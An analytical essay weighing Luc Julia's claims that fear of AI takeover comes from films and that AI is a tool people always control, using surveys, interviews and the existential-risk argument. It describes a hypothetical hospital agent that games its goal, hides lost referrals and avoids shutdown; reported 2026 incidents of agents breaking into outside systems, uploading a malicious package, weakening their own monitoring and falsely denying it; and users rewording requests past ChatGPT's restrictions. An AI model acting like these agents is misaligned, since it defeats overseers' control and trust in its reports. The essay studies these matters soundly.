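According to the book, disappointment caused both winters. Researchers promised too much, results came slowly, and their backers lost patience. Fear of machines plays no part in this account, so it supports Julia's warning about overselling but not his warning about fear. The account also leaves out how exaggeration helped the field. Colombain, presenting the book in 2019, says that McCarthy and his colleague Marvin Minsky adopted the idea of artificial intelligence in 1956 because they needed research money.

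The third AI winter hasn't come. It still could if LeCun is right about the bubble, but the cause would be high costs and low prices.

Fear could also stop research by persuading people to stop it. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who works at the French institute Inria, shares Julia's concern. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he said that talk of superintelligence becomes "very, very harmful" for technological development once it dominates public debate. CeSIA reports that leading researchers want to turn the companies' vague talk of interrupting their work into formal obligations. If they succeed, fear will have slowed AI research, much as Julia predicted, but they intend to slow it. Whether the slowdown would be harmful depends on whether the danger is real, so Julia can't use that harm as evidence against the danger.

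### What motives can show

Many people suspect the motives of those who warn about AI. Leroux and Larivée borrow the term "pompier pyromane", the firefighter who starts fires, from the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. They suspect technology leaders of warning about their own creations to keep up a respectable appearance. Musk fits the description well enough, since in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and founded his own AI company.

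In 2018 critics could also say that Musk didn't know the subject. Atkinson (2018) argued in a Fox Business piece, summarised on the website of the think tank ITIF, that Musk's expertise was in engineering and that computer scientists who build AI took "a completely different view". In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) observed that none of the very prominent public figures then warning about AI was an expert in it.

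This reply no longer works. The online journal Ill Will lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories of the letter that Musk signed. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, so he is unlikely to be promoting its products. Jordan suspects that young employees who resign over AI risk enjoy the attention, and he calls them naive people who don't do engineering work. Even if he is right about them, his description doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio.

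Motives matter when we have only somebody's word to go on. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announces that AI has entered the singularity, as he does in *Pour Sam Altman, l'intelligence artificielle est entrée dans la « singularité »*, we should remember that he sells AI. But anyone can check Good's argument, and its third step is doubtful whatever his motives were. The same standard applies to Julia, who sells books and lectures that argue against the singularity.

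## Terminator, Hollywood and the claim that people stay in control

Julia says that the fear of machines taking power comes from films and from the media that borrow their images. He also says that AI is a tool which a person always controls. That second claim, if it is right, could settle whether the fear is justified, whereas the first only explains where the fear came from.

### What Julia says about the films

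When Julia opened a French conference on AI and education in June 2023, he contrasted the AI of films such as *Terminator* with real AIs built for particular tasks, according to Video Highlight's summary of the talk, *L’intelligence artificielle n’existe pas, par Luc Julia*. He had made the same contrast a few years earlier in London Speaker Bureau's *Exclusive Interview with Luc Julia, co-creator of the Apple voice assistant SIRI*. When the interviewer asked whether Hollywood was preparing people for a future led by machines, Julia replied that "there is no basis for a potential takeover of the machines".

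Julia gave a more careful account to a master's student in Paris, who interviewed him and other AI researchers about AI on screen for *La représentation de l’« intelligence artificielle » dans les œuvres audiovisuelles de science-fiction* (Bec, 2020). He blamed the media more than the film-makers. The media present AI as RoboCop, he said, because this sells better than explaining that AI is only mathematics. RoboCop is an odd example, since he is a murdered policeman whom a company rebuilds with a machine body. Films set in the year 3000 didn't bother Julia, because nobody takes them for reality. But he called *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, "complètement stupide" (completely stupid), because he thought it pretended to be realistic. Some people have now fallen in love with chatbots, which weakens his objection.

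Julia also told Bec that scientists are good copiers who take ideas from science fiction, such as the communicator in *Star Trek*. In *Les imaginaires de l’intelligence artificielle*, Kyrou (2018) points out that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky helped Stanley Kubrick imagine HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If researchers and film-makers have borrowed from each other since the 1960s, Hollywood's AI and real AI have a longer shared history than Julia's contrast suggests.

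The fear is also older than Hollywood. Alex Coninx, a robotics researcher whom Bec interviewed, agrees with Julia that *Terminator* has done harm, and thinks no other work of science fiction has harmed robotics more. But Stéphane Doncieux, who also works in robotics, traced the fear to the Golem and Frankenstein. The computer scientist Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, 33 years before the first *Terminator* film, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

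### Do films cause the fear?

Most people have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of attitudes to AI in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though this figure doesn't separate the three. It also cites an analysis of *New York Times* articles that found coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. This counts against Julia's view that the media sell fear, at least for one large newspaper.

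The most detailed evidence on the takeover story comes from *Scary Robots*, for which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK before ChatGPT came out. They showed those who had heard of AI eight short claims about its future. The claim closest to *Terminator* was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Among respondents, 44% had come across this claim, 45% found it concerning and 7% found it exciting, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. The most worrying claims were about everyday life: 51% were concerned that AI would replace people in jobs and relationships, and 51% that people would come to prefer its company.

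Cave and colleagues also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, which fits Julia's complaint about false images. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. The researchers say this is too few to support any conclusion about the influence of films. People may also have forgotten where they got an idea, so the low number doesn't show that films had no influence.

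More recent polls count against Julia's argument. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a survey for the British Science Association in which 36% of the British public already thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. After ChatGPT arrived, people could compare the films with real AI tools. The UK government's repeated survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that a third of the public used chatbots at least monthly. As people's understanding and experience of AI grew, so did the share who expected it to do society more harm than good. If the fear came mainly from fiction, we'd expect using the real tools to reduce it. However, the question covered every kind of harm, so the growing pessimism may have little to do with fear of an AI takeover.

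The closest experiments here didn't test whether fiction causes the fear. Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined the charge that campaigners against autonomous weapons frighten people by calling them "killer robots". Support for a ban campaign was the same whether its name used that phrase or "fully autonomous weapons". She concludes that campaigners are channelling a fear people already have. But this result is only about a label, and a two-hour film could have a stronger effect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories that weren't about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but the experiments found no evidence that they reduced trust in politics. So fiction can change attitudes, but we can't predict which ones from the plot.

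None of these studies shows that films cause people to fear AI. Julia's claim is a reasonable guess about where people get their images of AI, but a much weaker one about why they are afraid. For example, Bec interviewed a 16-year-old who said his whole idea of AI came from the cinema, especially *Wall-E*, yet when asked if AI threatened humanity, he told her not to exaggerate.

### The hand on the hammer

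AI can do harm, Julia told UTC Interactions, just as he could use a hammer to drive in a nail or to smash someone's head. But "it's still a person holding the hammer handle". As an argument about control, this becomes:

1. AI is a tool, and a tool has no aims of its own.
2. So whatever an AI does, it does because people made it do so.
3. So people can always make it do something else, or stop it.
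4. So machines cannot take power from people, though people can use machines badly.

The first two steps have serious support. Kyrou quotes Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Ganascia points out that a person chooses what the system should maximise, and that the machine can't change this. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* cites critics who say AI lacks the capacity for intentional action and moral responsibility that a real collaborator needs.

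The phrase "made it do so" is ambiguous. People cause everything an AI does in the sense that they built and trained it, but they may not intend or foresee what it does. In his 2023 talk, for example, Julia described a Microsoft chatbot that became racist and sexist within 16 hours. He blamed biased training data and a badly adjusted setting that made the chatbot adapt to its audience. Both were human mistakes, and Microsoft could still shut the chatbot down. But nobody at Microsoft had wanted it to be racist, and having built it did not help them prevent that.

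The third step is true of a hammer because a hammer stops when its user lets go. To stay in control of an AI system, people have to notice a problem, understand it and still be able to intervene.

In his interview with Bec, Julia first says that people have total control of AI. He later qualifies this, saying that robots taking power on their own is completely impossible "pour le moment" (for the moment), but that they could take power if people gave it to them. He also credits apocalyptic science fiction with making people think about the danger.

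This position is better than the hammer comparison because it treats control as something people can give away. It is also very close to the plot of *Terminator*. In the films, the American military puts a computer system called Skynet in charge of its defences and removes human decisions from them. When the operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fights back.

### A danger that needs no hatred

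Many people who fear an AI catastrophe dislike the *Terminator* comparison as much as Julia does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, complained in a 2018 interview about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He and his interviewer, Sam Harris, both said they weren't worried about machines spontaneously turning malicious. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this exchange but thinks it is unfair to the films, because Skynet attacks people to protect itself, not because it hates them.

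Suppose a hospital's managers want patients to get treatment sooner, so they put an AI agent in charge of the waiting list and tell it to keep the list as short as possible. The agent discovers that the list also gets shorter when referrals go missing, so it starts losing them. If a manager found out, she would switch the agent off and the list would grow again, so hiding the missing referrals also helps the agent reach its goal. The agent can do all this without hating anybody or being conscious, as long as it is good at finding ways to shorten the list.

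In a hospital, this would be a scandal that ended when somebody found out. The argument for existential risk is about what happens when a system with the same flaw is far more capable:

1. People may build AI that is more capable than they are.
2. It may pursue a goal they did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off or take away its resources.
4. So such a system would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, and it might succeed.

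Julia objects mainly to the first step, but that step requires only capability, not a mind like ours. The step from having a reason to resist to actually resisting is more doubtful. Developers can train a system to accept correction, and it may never pursue any goal as single-mindedly as the hospital's agent does. The disagreement is largely about whether such training will still work on systems much more capable than today's, a question that comparing AI to a hammer doesn't help answer.

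The argument's likeness to a film doesn't refute it either. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which came out after astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter. Ord recalls that the films drew wide attention just as asteroid tracking was winning political support. *Armageddon* is an unreliable guide to astronomy, but asteroids do hit planets. Similarly, even if everyone who fears AI got the fear from *Terminator*, Julia would still have to say which step of the argument is wrong.

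### When the tool is an agent

In 2026 two of the largest AI companies described behaviour by their own agents that does not fit the hammer comparison well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

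In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Julia would probably answer that people built the agents, set the tasks, misconfigured the tests and wrote the instructions. He told London Speaker Bureau that machines act as they do because people have programmed them to. He could add that Anthropic's models were hacking because their testers had asked them to, and that the testers had given them false information about where they were.

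All of that is true, and it is a good reason to hold the companies responsible. But it also means that people can hold the handle without controlling where the hammer lands. A hammer can't go through a gate the builder left open and break a window next door, and it can't give a false account of what it hit. OpenAI couldn't fully explain what its own agents did. Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* argues that with an interactive agent we often don't know whether the user, the agent or the company that deployed it is steering. In OpenAI's two cases, a person gave the instructions, but the agents interpreted them in ways that went beyond what that person had asked for.

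These incidents are much weaker evidence for a takeover. They support the second step of the risk argument, that a system may pursue something people did not intend, but they don't show an agent trying to gain power for itself or one that people could no longer stop.

### What Julia fears, and what he wants done

Julia worries about people misusing AI. He told Bec that the mad scientist is real, meaning people with few ethics and outsized egos, and that society needs rules to stop them. In his December 2025 talk he said that ChatGPT would at first answer questions about making a bomb, and that people got round later restrictions by rewording their requests. In these cases a person controls the tool, but that doesn't limit the damage.

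Julia's second worry is errors. According to the notes on his talk, a lawyer's pleading went wrong, and mistakes tend to multiply as AIs learn from text that other AIs have generated.

Julia also objects to AI's environmental impact, which, according to El Khoury, his 2026 book treats as urgent and underreported. In 2023 he compared the 440 kilowatts used by a machine playing Go with the 20 watts used by a human. In 2025, according to the notes, he said that 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests use 1.5 litres of water, or 50 to 150 millilitres each. This looks far too high for an ordinary question. In 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini model uses 0.26 millilitres, although it left out the water that power stations use. The total can still be large, because ChatGPT has 900 million users a month, according to the notes, and long tasks need much more computing than short questions.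 Here too, Julia's remedy is specialised models, which can be smaller and need less data and power.

Julia favours regulating both how people use AI and which tools they may develop. In his 2023 talk he added that specialists have to educate the regulators first, and that rules usually arrive late, as they did for social networks. *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 British adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation.

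Julia told UTC Interactions that the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act are too general. His example is facial recognition. He says using it to watch a whole population is unacceptable, but surgeons could use it to help repair faces. He also thinks the EU is too slow. He'd be delighted if it could approve the surgical use within a month, but he expects it to take three years while other countries move ahead.

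The first complaint is weak, because the Act already distinguishes between uses. For example, it restricts police use of facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, but it doesn't ban the technology in surgery. A surgical tool might count as high-risk, in which case its maker would have to meet safety requirements before selling it. His complaint about speed is fairer. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it came into force in August 2024. The Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses without a new law, but it is unlikely to do so within a month.

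Rules about harmful uses would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, because the company was testing its models and nobody meant to attack the outside systems. Julia's other question, about which tools are acceptable to develop, does apply to the incidents.
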